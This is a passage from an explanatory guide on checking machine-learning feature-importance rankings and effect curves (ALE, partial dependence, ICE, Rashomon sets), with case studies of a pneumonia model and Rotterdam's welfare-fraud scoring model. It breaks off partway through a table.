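Partial dependence can average in predictions for impossible cases. If a model predicts walking speed from height and weight, the average prediction for a height of two metres includes people who weigh less than 50 kg. The model has to extrapolate to such people, just as it does when an analyst shuffles one of two related columns.

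Apley (2016), in *Visualizing the Effects of Predictor Variables in Black Box Supervised Learning Models*, proposed accumulated local effects (ALE) plots to avoid this. A revised version, written with Jingyu Zhu, appeared in 2020. The method changes each case only slightly:

1. Divide the feature's range into intervals that hold roughly equal numbers of cases.
2. For each case in an interval, run the model twice, once with the feature at the interval's lower edge and once at its upper edge. Leave the other features alone.
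3. Subtract the first output from the second, and average these differences over the cases in the interval.
4. Starting from the lowest interval, add up the averages. The running total is the curve.
5. Move the whole curve up or down so that its average over all cases is zero.

Let interval k run from zₖ₋₁ to zₖ and contain nₖ cases. At the upper edge of an interval, the height of the curve is the sum over all intervals up to that point:

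ALE = Σₖ (1/nₖ) Σᵢ [f(xᵢ with feature j set to zₖ) − f(xᵢ with feature j set to zₖ₋₁)] − constant

The inner sum covers only the cases in interval k, so the method might change a two-metre-tall person's height to 1.98 or 2.02 metres but never to 1.5. Because of the last step, zero on an ALE plot represents the average prediction, so a negative value means a below-average prediction, not a negative risk.

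Apley tested both methods on simulated data in which the outcome was x1 + x2², so the true effect of x1 was a straight line. The 200 training cases lay close to the line x1 = x2. For a decision tree trained on these data, the partial dependence curve was much too high at low values of x1, because the training data had no cases with low x1 and high x2 and the tree overestimated the outcome there. The ALE curve stayed close to the straight line. Apley then added noise to the outcome and trained neural networks on 50 fresh samples. The ALE curves were close to the true effect every time, while many of the partial dependence curves were too inaccurate to be useful.

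ALE also takes less computation, because it needs two predictions per case however many intervals there are, whereas partial dependence needs one per case for every value on the grid. On 30,162 US census records, an ALE curve took about nine seconds and a partial dependence curve about nine minutes. The two curves were nearly identical in that example.

A two-feature ALE plot is easy to misread because it shows only what remains of the joint effect after subtracting the two single-feature curves. Apley plotted age and weekly working hours this way, in log-odds, for the census model, which predicts whether a person earns more than $50,000. For 75-year-olds, the surface falls by 0.5 as hours go from 35 to 80, which looks as if longer hours reduce their chance of a high income. With the curve for hours added back, their log-odds rise by about 0.6. A two-feature partial dependence plot normally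 shows the whole joint effect, so readers need to know which kind of plot they are looking at.

### Three curves for one model

The methods can disagree even when the model extrapolates perfectly. Suppose a model multiplies its two inputs, f = x1·x2, and x1 and x2 are equal for every person and spread evenly between 0 and 1. An analyst could draw three different curves for x1.

Partial dependence sets x1 to v for everyone and leaves x2 unchanged. The average of x2 is ½, so the curve is v/2. It shows what the average output would be if everyone had the value v for x1. A lender would want to know this if it stopped collecting a piece of information and entered the same default figure for every applicant.

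Averaging the model's outputs for people whose x1 is actually v gives v², because their x2 is also v. This curve shows an auditor what scores these people receive, but it cannot separate the effect of x1 from the effect of x2.

The ALE curve shows how the output responds to small changes around each value of x1 among people who have about that value. In four intervals of x1, each 0.25 wide, the average x2 is 0.125, 0.375, 0.625 and 0.875. Moving x1 across an interval changes the output by 0.25 times x2, so the average changes are 0.031, 0.094, 0.156 and 0.219. Starting from zero, the running totals are 0.031, 0.125, 0.281 and 0.5, which match the formula v²/2.

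| Value of x1 | Partial dependence, v/2 | ALE from zero, v²/2 | Average among people with that value, v² |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.125 | 0.031 | 0.063 |
| 0.50 | 0.250 | 0.125 | 0.250 |
| 0.75 | 0.375 | 0.281 | 0.563 |
| 1.00 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 1.000 |

If someone has 0.8 on both inputs and a clerk mistypes x1 as 0.9, the output rises by 0.08, from 0.64 to 0.72. Between 0.8 and 0.9, the ALE curve rises by 0.085, partial dependence by 0.05 and the third curve by 0.17. ALE comes closest because it measures small changes among similar people, but it is a poor guide to large changes. The ALE curve rises by 0.5 over its full length, while moving x1 from 0 to 1 would raise this person's output by 0.8.

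If the model added its inputs instead of multiplying them, partial dependence and ALE would agree exactly, and only the third curve would be misleading about x1. Apley considers a similar product, with both inputs centred on zero and positively correlated, for which partial dependence is flat and ALE is U-shaped. Apley regards the choice between them as "largely academic", because nobody should interpret single-feature curves alone when the interaction is so strong. That is sound advice for a statistician who can draw the two-feature plot, but when an overseer receives only single-feature curves, the developer's choice of method determines whether x1 appears to matter at all.

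### What the curves of a pneumonia model revealed

The best-known discovery from such curves concerns pneumonia. In the mid-1990s, a large US project compared ways of predicting which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the others at home. Caruana, Lou and colleagues recount in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (2015) that neural networks were the most accurate. But a less accurate system, which learned readable rules, had learned a rule that patients with asthma had a lower risk of dying.

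This is the asthma pattern described earlier. The aggressive treatment behind it usually meant that patients went straight to intensive care. Caruana (2017) adds in *Transparent ML* that people with asthma tend to seek care sooner.

The team chose logistic regression, a simpler model that adds up weighted inputs, over the neural networks. Logistic regression had learned the same thing about asthma, but the team could see the weight and change it. They could also have repaired the neural networks, for instance by retraining them without asthma patients, but they worried about errors they had not found. If pregnant women also received more intensive treatment, for example, a network might have learned that pregnancy lowers the risk, and no one would have noticed.

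Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues returned to one of the project's datasets, with 14,199 patients and 46 features. They used a generalized additive model, which computes a patient's risk score, in log-odds, as a sum:

risk score = baseline + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + a few terms for pairs of features

Each f is a curve that the algorithm learns from the data, and each pair term is a heat map. The pneumonia model has 46 curves and 10 heat maps. A patient's score is the sum of one value from each curve and heat map, so the 56 plots together are the whole model, not summaries that an analyst computed afterwards by averaging over imaginary patients.

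The curve for asthma again showed a lower risk. Because the curve was part of the model, the researchers could repair the model by deleting the curve or redrawing it so that asthma raised the risk, whereas redrawing a random forest's partial dependence plot would change only the picture. Deleting the asthma curve may not be enough, because asthma would then have no effect on the predicted risk, and the researchers believe that patients with asthma face a much higher risk outside hospital. The records contain little evidence of how much higher, so a doctor would have to supply the figure.

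Other curves showed patterns that the 1990s team had missed. Chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain also lowered the predicted risk, and the researchers suspect that earlier and more aggressive care is again the cause. According to *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, they believe the original neural network had learned such patterns too. Nobody knew, because the rule-based system had produced no rules about chest pain or heart disease.

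The curve for heart rate exposed a problem with the records. The model predicted a high risk for very slow and very fast heart rates but did not distinguish between rates from 40 to 120, because no patient had a recorded rate in that range. Staff had apparently treated all such rates as normal and entered them as zero, as they did when nobody took a measurement. The records showed a zero for 91% of patients. If a hospital recorded a normal rate as 75, the model would receive a value that was absent from its training data.

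Even an exact curve doesn't show what caused its shape. The risk score for age is flat up to 50, rises after that, and has small jumps at 67 and 86. The researchers suggest that retirement or a change of insurance might explain the first jump, and that doctors treating patients over 85 differently might explain the second. But they warn that the second jump may be an artefact, and that adding or removing features and retraining the model could change any of the curves.

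Making the model readable did not make it less accurate here. The researchers measured accuracy by AUC, the chance that a model gives a randomly chosen patient who died a higher predicted risk than a randomly chosen survivor. The additive model with pair terms scored 0.858, compared with 0.846 for a random forest and 0.843 for logistic regression.

### How much of a model its curves capture

The curves of a forest or a neural network, unlike those of an additive model, usually leave out part of how the model uses its inputs. In *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce* (September 2026), Selbæk and Hammer proposed a way to measure how much is left out. If the curves describe how a model uses its inputs, it should be possible to rebuild the model's predictions from them. For each new case, Selbæk and Hammer read one value off each feature's curve, added these values to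 a baseline, and compared the total with the model's prediction.

The researchers applied this test to partial dependence, ALE, SHAP and LIME, which fits a simple linear model around each case. SHAP and LIME produce a separate set of numbers for every case, so the researchers first averaged these into curves. They ran the tests on 13 real datasets and four types of model: random forests, gradient boosting, neural networks and support vector machines. The score, R², is 1 if the rebuilt predictions match the model's exactly and 0 if they are only as accurate as always predicting the model's average output.

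| Method | R² with the curves added as they are | R² after rescaling each curve |
|---|---|---|
| Partial dependence | 0.702 | 0.805 |
| ALE | 0.713 | 0.806 |
| SHAP | 0.798 | 0.823 |
| LIME | 0.540 | 0.762 |

The difference between partial dependence and ALE is not statistically significant, although ALE should have an advantage on these real datasets because their inputs are related. Selbæk and Hammer suggest that interactions between features may cancel out this advantage, but they did not test this.

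The second column allows one fitted multiplier per curve, which stretches or flattens the curve without altering its shape. This closes most of the gap between partial dependence and SHAP, so many of the partial dependence curves probably had roughly the right shape but the wrong height. An overseer should therefore trust a curve's vertical range less than its shape. The researchers estimate that leaving the curves unscaled loses 1% to 2% of R² for typical data, but that estimate comes from simulations with a correlation of 0.3. On the real datasets, rescaling raised the score for partial dependence by about 15%.

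The study also includes a proof that, when the inputs are independent, no sum of single-input curves approximates the model better than the sum of its partial dependence curves. Any remaining error is due to interactions. If x1 and x2 were independent in the model x1·x2, for example, the two curves together would reproduce 6/7 (86%) of the variation in the output.

The proof no longer applies when the inputs are related. If x1 and x2 are equal, as in the earlier comparison, the two ALE curves add up to the model's exact output and score 1, while the partial dependence curves score 0.94. The averages among people with each value score 0, because each of their curves already contains the effect of both inputs, so adding them counts both effects twice.

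The simulations and the real data fit this account. SHAP did slightly worse than partial dependence on all five simulated designs with independent inputs, by 0.005 on average, but better on 12 of the 13 real datasets. Selbæk and Hammer conclude that how much of a model an explanation can convey depends less on the method than on how strongly the inputs depend on one another.

That conclusion holds better for partial dependence, ALE and SHAP than for LIME, which performed far worse on the real data. The type of model also matters. In simulations with a correlation of 0.85, partial dependence curves scored 0.91 for random forests but only 0.54 for neural networks, presumably because a forest's predictions stay within the range of its training data even for implausible cases. The averages may also overstate how well partial dependence performs, since the researchers left out one dataset on which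 its curves for a support vector machine failed so badly that they dominated every average. The researchers disclose the omission and acknowledge that it removed the clearest real example of the failure their theory predicts.

The study is also relevant to whether a developer needs an unreadable model. The original models predicted the real outcomes with an average AUC of 0.917, compared with 0.890 for the predictors rebuilt from partial dependence curves. An additive model trained directly on the data reached 0.900, and its curves, like those of the pneumonia model, describe it completely. An overseer can ask the developer to run the same comparison on its own data, and to justify the less readable model if the difference is that small.

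## Checking a ranking or a curve before relying on it

Even a correctly computed ranking or curve can mislead, but an overseer who knows what to look for can catch most of the problems. Some checks need only the model and some cases to run through it, while others require the developer to do some retraining.

| What may be wrong | Warning sign | What the check takes |
|---|---|---|
| The average hides opposite effects | Curves for individual cases slope in different directions | The model and some cases |
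| The result is mostly noise | The order of the features, or the slope of a curve, changes from sample to sample | The model and some cases, with outcomes for a ranking |
| The model is extrapolating | Shuffled cases lie far from the training cases | A random forest trained for the purpose, and its training data |
| The ranking is peculiar to one model | Equally accurate models rely on the feature to very different degrees | Several models, or the means to train them |
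| The chart describes other people or another version of the model | The overseer's own chart looks different | The model and the overseer's own cases |

### Looking behind the average

Suppose a model predicts a risk from two facts about each person, a and g, each of which is either +1 or −1:

risk = 0.5 + 0.3·a·g

For instance, a might be +1 for people who moved house in the past year and −1 for everyone else, and g might be +1 for people over 40 and −1 for everyone else. Half the people moved, half are over 40, and the two are independent. The predicted risk is 0.8 when a and g have the same sign and 0.2 when they differ.

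To draw the partial dependence plot for a, an analyst sets a to +1 for everyone. Half of the people get a prediction of 0.8 and half get 0.2, so the average is 0.5. Setting a to −1 also gives 0.5. The plot is therefore flat, wrongly suggesting that moving house makes no difference. Changing a actually moves every person's predicted risk by 0.6, upwards for people over 40 and downwards for everyone else. An ALE plot would be flat too, because it averages the same rises and falls. Comparing the average risk of the two age groups would not help either, since both averages are 0.5.

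Permutation importance does detect the effect. Shuffling a gives half of the people the opposite of their real value, which changes their predictions by 0.6, or 0.36 when squared, while the other half keep their predictions. If the model's probabilities are right, the average squared error therefore rises by 0.18, from 0.16 to 0.34, which is worse than the 0.25 from predicting 0.5 for everybody. A high importance score beside a flat curve is therefore a warning sign that an overseer can spot without running anything.

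The follow-up is to draw a curve for each person. Goldstein, Kapelner and colleagues (2013) named these individual conditional expectation (ICE) curves in *Peeking Inside the Black Box*. Each shows how the model's output for one person changes as one feature changes and the rest of the record stays the same. They take no extra computation, because a partial dependence curve is their average. In the table of predictions for Ana, Ben, Carla and Dev, each borrower's row is an ICE curve. In the example with a and g, half of the ICE curves rise from 0.2 to 0.8 and half fall from 0.8 to 0.2, so the plot looks like an X.

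If a feature has the same effect on everyone, its ICE curves are parallel. Curves that spread apart or cross suggest an interaction. Padmanabhan and colleagues found such curves in a heart-disease model. Some patients' predicted risk rose sharply between two types of chest pain, and one feature had a U-shaped curve for only some patients.

Curves that start at different heights are hard to compare by eye, so Goldstein and colleagues also draw a centred version, which subtracts each curve's starting value so that all begin at zero. The four borrowers' centred curves end at 0.10, 0.14, 0.20 and 0.28, so three missed payments add nearly three times as much to Dev's risk as to Ana's. In log-odds, however, the four increases are 1.9, 1.7, 1.7 and 1.6, so the curves are close to parallel. An overseer who sees curves spread apart should ask for the plot on the other scale before concluding that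 the model treats people differently. Curves that slope in opposite directions do so on both scales.

Goldstein and colleagues give a real example that closely resembles the X. They trained a model on 156 patients from a depression trial, who had received either cognitive therapy or the drug paroxetine, to predict how severe their symptoms would be after 15 weeks. The partial dependence plot for treatment was flat, but the ICE curves crossed. Switching treatment changed individual predictions by up to 3 points in either direction on the rating scale, a range almost 20% as wide as that of the patients' actual scores. When the researchers coloured the curves by marital status, they found that the model generally predicted better results from therapy for married patients and from the drug for unmarried ones.

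This does not establish that marriage affects how well the drug works, because ICE curves can also differ due to noise or overfitting, as Padmanabhan and colleagues warn. Goldstein and colleagues offer a test that a non-specialist can take part in. The analyst creates 19 artificial data sets in which the feature does not interact with any other, trains the same kind of model on each, and hides the real ICE plot among the 19 resulting plots. A viewer guessing at random has a 1 in 20 chance of picking the real one. The real plot was easy to identify for the depression trial but easy to confuse with an artificial one for a model of wine quality, so the evidence for an interaction in the wine model was weak.

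With thousands of cases, ICE curves overlap too much to read, which *Beyond Additive Decompositions* (2026) calls the "spaghetti plot" problem. The curves also don't show which other feature makes them differ. Colouring them by a feature works only if the analyst guesses the right one.

### Scores for interactions, and curves for separate groups

Some measures reduce the strength of an interaction to a single number. Herbinger, Wright and colleagues (2023), in *Decomposing Global Feature Effects Based on Feature Interactions*, describe the H-statistic, which Jerome Friedman and Bogdan Popescu proposed in 2008. It measures how much of the variation in the model's output remains after subtracting the partial dependence on the feature and the partial dependence on all the other features together:

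H² = Σ (f − PD of the feature − PD of the rest)² / Σ f²

The sums run over the cases, after each term is shifted to have an average of zero. If the feature does not interact with any other feature, H² is 0. In the example, both partial dependence terms are flat, so they are zero after the shift and H² is 1.

Values in between are hard to judge because no one has settled what counts as high. The statistic also has the same weakness as partial dependence when features are related. In a simulation by Herbinger and colleagues, even a feature that had no effect on the outcome scored above zero.

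If a feature's effects on individual cases cancel out when averaged, an importance score based on the spread of its partial dependence curve would be zero. *Global Sensitivity Analysis for Engineering Design Based on Individual Conditional Expectations* (2025) proposes computing importance from the individual conditional expectation (ICE) curves instead, before they are averaged.

For an overseer, it is usually more helpful to see separate curves for groups of cases that the model treats alike. *REPID* (2022) introduced a way to find such groups for one feature at a time, and Herbinger and colleagues extended it to several features at once in a method called GADGET. It works much like growing a decision tree:

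1. Shift each ICE curve so that its own average is zero.
2. Measure how far the curves lie from their average curve, using squared distances.
3. Try splitting the cases in two at each value of each candidate feature, and measure the distances again within the two groups.
4. Keep the split that reduces the total most.
5. Repeat within each group until further splits gain little.

In the example, every shifted curve lies 0.3 above or below the flat average, so its squared distance from the average is 0.09. Splitting on g reduces this distance to zero. The overseer then sees one curve that rises from 0.2 to 0.8 for people over 40 and another that falls from 0.8 to 0.2 for everyone else. On real bicycle rental data, the method split the hour-of-day effect into separate curves for working days and other days.

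The groups are themselves estimates. When Herbinger and colleagues gave two features a correlation of 0.9 and trained neural networks, the version of their method based on partial dependence first split on the wrong feature in 30% of runs, while the version based on ALE always first split on the right one. Splitting further makes the curves within each group more alike but gives the reader more plots, so someone has to decide when to stop.

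The researchers also designed a test for whether an interaction is more than noise. It shuffles the outcomes among the cases, retrains the model, and records how much the curves differ by chance. On simulated data with no real effects, the test raised a false alarm about 5% of the time, as intended. An overseer would need the developer to run it, because it requires retraining the model.

### Measuring the noise

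A ranking computed on one set of cases would come out differently on another. Suppose that in the lender's ranking income scores 0.004 and account age 0.003. To find out whether that order means anything, an analyst can resample the held-out loans:

1. Draw 2,000 loans at random from the 2,000 held-out loans, allowing the same loan to come up more than once.
2. Compute the importance of every feature on this new sample.
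3. Repeat 500 times.
4. For each feature, discard the lowest 2.5% and the highest 2.5% of the scores. The rest form a 95% interval.

If the interval for missed payments is 0.009 to 0.017 and the one for account age is 0.000 to 0.006, missed payments clearly matter more. To compare income with account age, the analyst should count the samples in which income ranks higher. If it ranks higher in 300 of the 500 samples, the order is not much better than a coin toss, and a developer should not present it as a finding.

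An overseer should also ask what any error bars on a chart measure. Bars based only on shuffling the same 2,000 loans many times are generally too short, because they show how much the result varies between shuffles but not how much it would vary with another 2,000 borrowers.

Partial dependence curves are noisy for a similar reason. In the example with a and g, suppose the analyst has a sample of 100 people and 60 of them are over 40. The average prediction is then 0.56 with a set to +1 and 0.44 with a set to −1, so the curve rises by 12 percentage points, although it would be flat for the whole population. About 6% of samples of 100 will be at least this lopsided in either direction.

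Heiß, Bögel and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing Error Sources in Global Feature Effect Estimation*, worked out where such errors come from. They compare a plotted curve with the curve that the true relationship in the world would produce, and divide the difference into four parts:

- **Model bias**: this kind of model gets the relationship systematically wrong.
- **Model variance**: training on different data would have produced a different model.
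- **Estimation bias**: the method of drawing the curve is systematically off, for example because ALE uses intervals of a certain width.
- **Estimation variance**: the curve depends on which cases the analyst happened to use.

An overseer studying how a deployed model behaves needs to consider only the two estimation errors, because the model's own mistakes are part of its behaviour. All four errors matter to anyone using the curve to learn how the world works.

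The variance of a partial dependence estimate at each point equals the variance of the ICE curves' heights there, divided by the number of cases. With a and g, the heights are 0.8 and 0.2, which have a variance of 0.09. The standard error is therefore √(0.09/100), or 0.03, with 100 people and about 0.007 with 2,000. If the curves are centred and the model contains no interaction involving the feature, the curves all coincide and this source of noise disappears.

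ALE needs more data because each step in the curve uses only the cases in one interval. Splitting 2,000 loans into 20 intervals leaves 100 for each step. Errors in early steps carry through to the rest of the curve.

Heiß and colleagues also studied whether to draw the curves using training data or held-out data, a choice practitioners disagree about. Held-out data are cleaner in theory, because a model may have memorised its training cases. The researchers simulated three kinds of data, with 1,250 or 10,000 cases, and trained additive models and boosted trees, some of them deliberately overfitted. They drew the curves on all the data, which the model had also trained on; on a held-out fifth; and by cross-validation. Cross-validation trains five models, draws each one's curve on the fifth of the data it did not see, and averages the curves.

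Using training data introduced hardly any bias, even in the overfitted models. The number of cases mattered much more. The table shows the variance of the curves for one feature in the overfitted boosted trees, with 1,250 cases.

| Data used to draw the curve | Partial dependence | ALE |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | 0.226 | 0.101 |
| Held-out fifth | 0.242 | 0.602 |
| Cross-validation | 0.129 | 0.099 |

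The advice for curves, which are computed without the outcomes, therefore differs from the advice for permutation importance, where held-out data are safer. An overseer need not reject a partial dependence plot because the developer drew it on training data, but should be suspicious of an ALE plot drawn on a few hundred cases. The study covered only data with few features and did not examine what happens when the people in the training data differ from those the model will be used on.

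Cross-validation gave the steadiest curves overall, but its result is an average over five models, none of which is the one in use. It is therefore more suitable for a researcher studying the data than for an overseer who has to approve a particular model.

Sengupta, Maharjan and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable Explanations or Random Noise?*, propose measuring an explanation's stability as 1/(1 + D), where D is the average change in the explanation after small changes to the inputs, the features, the model or the data. They report that popular methods, including SHAP, often do badly. The index is meaningful only if D is on a sensible scale. If an importance score doubles from 0.01 to 0.02 and D is the difference, the index is still 0.99. A perfectly stable explanation can also be wrong, as the flat curve for feature a would be in any large sample.

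### Testing for extrapolation

Shuffling related features can force a model to extrapolate, and *TRIP* tests whether this has happened in a random forest. Each tree predicts from a group of training cases, so a prediction has little basis if those cases are unlike the shuffled one.

The test measures the average distance between each shuffled case and the training cases behind its prediction. Some distance is normal even when a feature is unrelated to the others, so the developer adds a column of random numbers before training. The distances after shuffling that column serve as a baseline. The test then calculates the probability, or p-value, that a gap at least as large as the one observed between the feature and the baseline would arise by chance. A very low p-value indicates that shuffling the feature makes the forest extrapolate.

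The test works only for forests, and it requires the training data and a forest trained with the random column included. An overseer cannot apply it to a finished model, so they would in practice ask the developer for the result.

In simulations with 500 cases, the outcome was the sum of eight features plus a little noise. When two of the features were correlated, their p-values were between 0.0001 and 0.0002, while the median for each of the six unrelated features was well above 0.5. The test also worked when two features were the sine and cosine of the same random angle. The two are uncorrelated, although each nearly determines the other, so a developer who checked only a table of correlations would have missed the dependence.

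In another simulation, six features formed two groups of three, with a correlation of 0.75 within each group, and two features were independent. Ordinary permutation importance ranked the two independent features last, while conditional importance, used as the ground truth, ranked them first. The test flagged all six correlated features. With a correlation of 0.25, most p-values fell between 0.3 and 0.8, and the importance scores were only slightly too high.

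A low p-value shows that the forest is extrapolating, but its ranking may still be right. The Boston housing comparison by Borgonovo and colleagues showed that forests can extrapolate without much harm. When the p-value is low, it makes sense to compute conditional scores for the flagged features and see whether the order changes.

A high p-value is reassuring only if the model has few features. With many features, all cases are roughly equally far apart, and the test stops detecting extrapolation. This problem appeared with far fewer features than the thousands found in genetic data. The suggested remedy is to condense the features into a handful of combinations first, but an overseer who wants to know about one input may find it hard to use a score for a combination of many.

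ICE plots offer a cruder check that works for any model. Goldstein and colleagues mark each curve with a dot at that case's actual value, so long stretches without dots show where the model is extrapolating. In their neural network model of wine, the predicted quality of many low-alcohol wines fell and then rose as pH increased, but no dots lay on the rising part. The network had probably carried over a pattern from stronger wines, and a winemaker would have had no evidence for acting on that part of the curve.

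An overseer can also ask to see 20 of the shuffled records. If several describe a 19-year-old with a 30-year-old credit account, the scores for age and account length need rechecking.

### Comparing equally accurate models

A ranking can pass all of these checks and still describe only one model among many that would have done the job equally well. The range of reliance that Fisher and colleagues propose shows how much this matters. They start from a reference model and a family of possible models, such as all linear models with coefficients below some limit. A model counts as good if:

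error of the model ≤ error of the reference model + a chosen tolerance

Analysts collect the models that predict well, then find the one that relies least on a feature and the one that relies most. Statisticians call this collection a Rashomon set, after Akira Kurosawa's film in which four witnesses describe the same event differently.

The lender's model has an error of 0.075. Shuffling account age raises the error to 0.078, so the model's reliance on account age is 0.078/0.075, or 1.04. Suppose the lender would accept any model with an error up to 0.077, and reliance on account age among those models ranges from 1.00 to 1.15. The lender could then use a model that ignores account age with little loss of accuracy, and another developer might have built an acceptable model that relied on it much more. The score of 1.04 is correct for this model, but it does not show how much account age matters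 in the data.

The lower end of the range is often more informative than the upper end. If it is well above 1, every good model in the family relies on the feature, which is evidence about the data and not just about one developer's choices. If it is 1, at least one good model does not rely on the feature, and when the feature is sensitive, an overseer can ask why the developer chose a model that does. The alternative model may still rely on a proxy, such as first names in place of sex.

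Fisher and colleagues applied the idea to COMPAS, the commercial program for predicting reoffending. They could not run the program, so they used records of 3,373 defendants in Broward County to train models to imitate its scores for the risk of violent reoffending. They divided the features into two groups and shuffled the features within each group together.

| Features shuffled | Reliance of the reference model | Range among good models | 95% interval for the range |
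|---|---|---|---|
| Race and sex | 1.09 | 1.00 to 1.56 | 1.00 to 1.73 |
| Age, prior offences and whether the charge is a felony | 2.78 | 1.77 to 3.61 | 1.62 to 3.96 |

A model could imitate COMPAS about as well as the reference model while relying on race and sex several times as much. Shuffling them raises the reference model's error by only 9% but could raise another model's by up to 56%, so checking only the reference model could lead a reader to underestimate how much they matter. Even so, the two ranges do not overlap, and the researchers conclude that race and sex play somewhere between no role and a modest role in the scores.

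That conclusion assumes that the family includes at least one good model that relies on race and sex as much as COMPAS relies on them or on proxies missing from the records. Outsiders cannot check this assumption. The choice of family also limits the result in the second row, because no model in the family, good or bad, could have a reliance above 3.61, while COMPAS itself might.

To test what happens when the family is wrong, the researchers fitted straight-line models to increasingly curved relationships. At moderate curvature, their intervals still contained the true reliance, while intervals from simply resampling and retraining had begun to miss it. At stronger curvature both methods failed, and larger samples generally made this worse because the intervals narrowed around the wrong answer. The extra protection came with wider intervals, typically two to four times as wide as those from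 resampling.

Finding the two ends of the range is a hard optimisation problem. Fisher and colleagues solved it for linear models and one flexible family, but not for neural networks. A rougher alternative is to ask the developer for the ten best models it trained and rejected, and to compute the same ranking for each. Ten models will rarely include the extremes, so this understates the range. Even so, if a feature ranks first for some of the ten and sixth for others, its position depends on which model the developer picked.

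### Redrawing the chart on one's own data

A vendor's chart describes the cases and the model version that the vendor used. In *On the Robustness of Global Feature Effect Explanations*, Baniecki, Casalicchio and colleagues (2024) calculated how far a curve can move when either changes.

For a change in the data, the limit for partial dependence is:

change in the curve ≤ 2 × B × distance between the two populations

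B is the largest output the model can give, which is 1 if the output is a probability. The distance compares the two populations on every feature except the plotted one. It is the largest difference between the share of one population and the share of the other that falls into any one group. It ranges from 0 for identical populations to 1 for populations that don't overlap.

In the example with a and g, suppose half of the vendor's customers are over 40 but 70% of the buyer's are. The distance is 0.2, so the limit on the change is 0.4. The actual change is smaller, with the curve for the buyer's customers running from 0.38 to 0.62 instead of staying flat at 0.5. For the same model, the vendor's plot shows no effect of moving house and the buyer's shows an effect of 24 percentage points.

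The limit describes the worst case. For a curve at 0.5, it adds no information once the distance exceeds 0.25, because probabilities lie between 0 and 1 and the curve cannot move by more than 0.5. The corresponding limit for ALE depends on how steeply the model's output can change, and it grows from left to right along the curve because ALE adds up its steps. It gives no guarantee for decision trees, because their outputs change in sudden jumps.

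When a model changes, its partial dependence can move by no more than the largest change in any prediction, including predictions for combinations of features that never occur. In the comparison of three models, models A and C give identical predictions for every real person, yet their partial dependence curves for x1 have slopes of 1 and 2. A vendor who updates a model therefore has to redraw the plots even if the model's outputs on real cases are unchanged.

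Baniecki and colleagues also tested whether the plots change when the model does. They added random noise to the weights of neural networks trained on six data sets, one layer after another. On one set of credit data, this reduced accuracy from 75% to about 50%. The partial dependence curves changed noticeably, but the ALE curves changed much less. An ALE plot that looks the same after an update is therefore weak evidence that the model still behaves the same way.

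Whoever controls the data or the model can produce a misleading plot, so overseers should compute plots on their own data. A hospital can draw partial dependence and ALE curves from last month's patients immediately, but for a permutation ranking it must wait to learn which of them were readmitted. If the vendor will not hand over the model, the hospital can ask the vendor to run it on the hospital's own cases, including the altered copies of each record, and return the predictions. It should also ask the vendor to confirm in writing which version of the model produced them.

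## A worked inspection of Rotterdam's welfare-fraud model

In March 2023, the newsroom Lighthouse Reports and the magazine WIRED published an inspection of a model that the Dutch city of Rotterdam had used to choose welfare recipients for investigation. The reporters had both the city's importance ranking and the model, so they could compare the ranking with the model's behaviour.

About 30,000 people in Rotterdam receive welfare each year. From 2017 to 2021, the model gave each of them a risk score between 0 and 1, and the city investigated the roughly 1,000 people with the highest scores. The consulting firm Accenture built the first version. The city took over development in 2018 and retrained the model every year.

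Lighthouse Reports' *A detailed explainer on what we did and how we did it* describes the version used in 2020 and 2021 as a gradient boosting model with 315 inputs and 500 decision trees, each containing up to nine questions. The inputs included age, gender, neighbourhood, relationships and language. *Inside the Suspicion Machine* (2023), a WIRED article republished by the Pulitzer Center, reports that 54 inputs recorded caseworkers' subjective judgments. During an investigation, officials could check bank statements or visit a person's home, where they reportedly counted toothbrushes. Some people lost benefits over small errors.

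### What the city handed over

Lighthouse Reports sent more than 100 records requests across a dozen countries, according to its *Unprecedented experiment on welfare surveillance algorithm reveals discrimination* (2023). Of the dozens of cities it contacted, only Rotterdam would share its code. The city first released the code, a list of the inputs with their relative importance, its performance tests and a handbook for its data scientists. In autumn 2022, after months of negotiation and facing a possible court case, it agreed to hand over the model file.

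Officials refused to release the training data, citing privacy, and sent a web page of histograms instead. The reporters found the underlying records in the page's source code. These covered 12,707 people but did not include their names. The city later confirmed that it had disclosed the records by accident.

The reporters could compute partial dependence, but not permutation importance or the error rates for each group, because the records did not show who had broken the rules.

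The reporters took nearly two years to gather the material. The first full public account of how the model worked came six years after its introduction, according to Feathers in *It Takes a Small Miracle to Learn Basic Facts About Government Algorithms*. The city had stopped using the model by then.

### What the importance ranking left open

Age came first in the city's ranking, with nearly three times the importance of the second input. Anyone with that list could have asked the city why age counted so heavily, but the list didn't show whether youth or old age raised the score, at what age the score changed most, or whether the effect was the same for men and women. By running the model, the reporters found that it gave younger people higher scores on average. If the city's ranking used split gain, it would also have favoured age because age has many distinct values.

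The ranking was probably a poor guide to the importance of language. About 20 inputs described which languages a person spoke, how good their Dutch was and whether they had met the legal language requirement. Each was ranked separately, so they could all rank well below age and still have a large effect together. When the reporters changed the inputs for Dutch proficiency as a group, the model was 2.22 times as likely to flag people with poor Dutch as people with good Dutch. This mattered because the model had no input for ethnicity, and language was the strongest proxy for it that the reporters could identify.

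A ranking also doesn't show what an input contains. Caseworkers could write general comments about a person, but the system stored only a 1 for any comment and a 0 for a blank field. A note that someone "shows desire to achieve results" therefore had the same effect as a note that they showed none. The input for spoken language was coded 0 for half the people in the data, and the city did not know what that code meant.

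### Scoring everyone twice

To isolate the effect of gender, the reporters made two copies of the 12,707 records, set everyone to male in one and to female in the other, and ran the model on both. They did the same for the other inputs, using several copies where an input had several values. For the number of days at the current address, for example, they used 0, 1, 10, 100 and 1,000.

The average score of each copy is the height of the partial dependence plot at that value. The reporters called the test "controlled statistical parity" rather than partial dependence. Strictly, that term means comparing people who differ in one characteristic and match in all the others. Such pairs hardly exist when there are 315 inputs, so the reporters created them by editing the records.

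Changing only age moved the average score from 0.45 to 0.559, a range of 0.109. Changing only gender moved it by nearly 0.02.

The reporters also calculated what share of each copy scored above the city's high-risk threshold, which they set at the score exceeded by 10% of the original records. This is also partial dependence, with the flagging decision as the output instead of the score. About 9.0% of the all-male copy and 11.3% of the all-female copy exceeded the threshold, so being a woman made someone about 1.25 times as likely to be flagged.

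For comparison, the reporters looked at the scores of real people, grouped by sex, parenthood and other characteristics, without changing anything. The two methods gave different results.

| Comparison | Real groups as they are | Only this characteristic changed |
|---|---|---|
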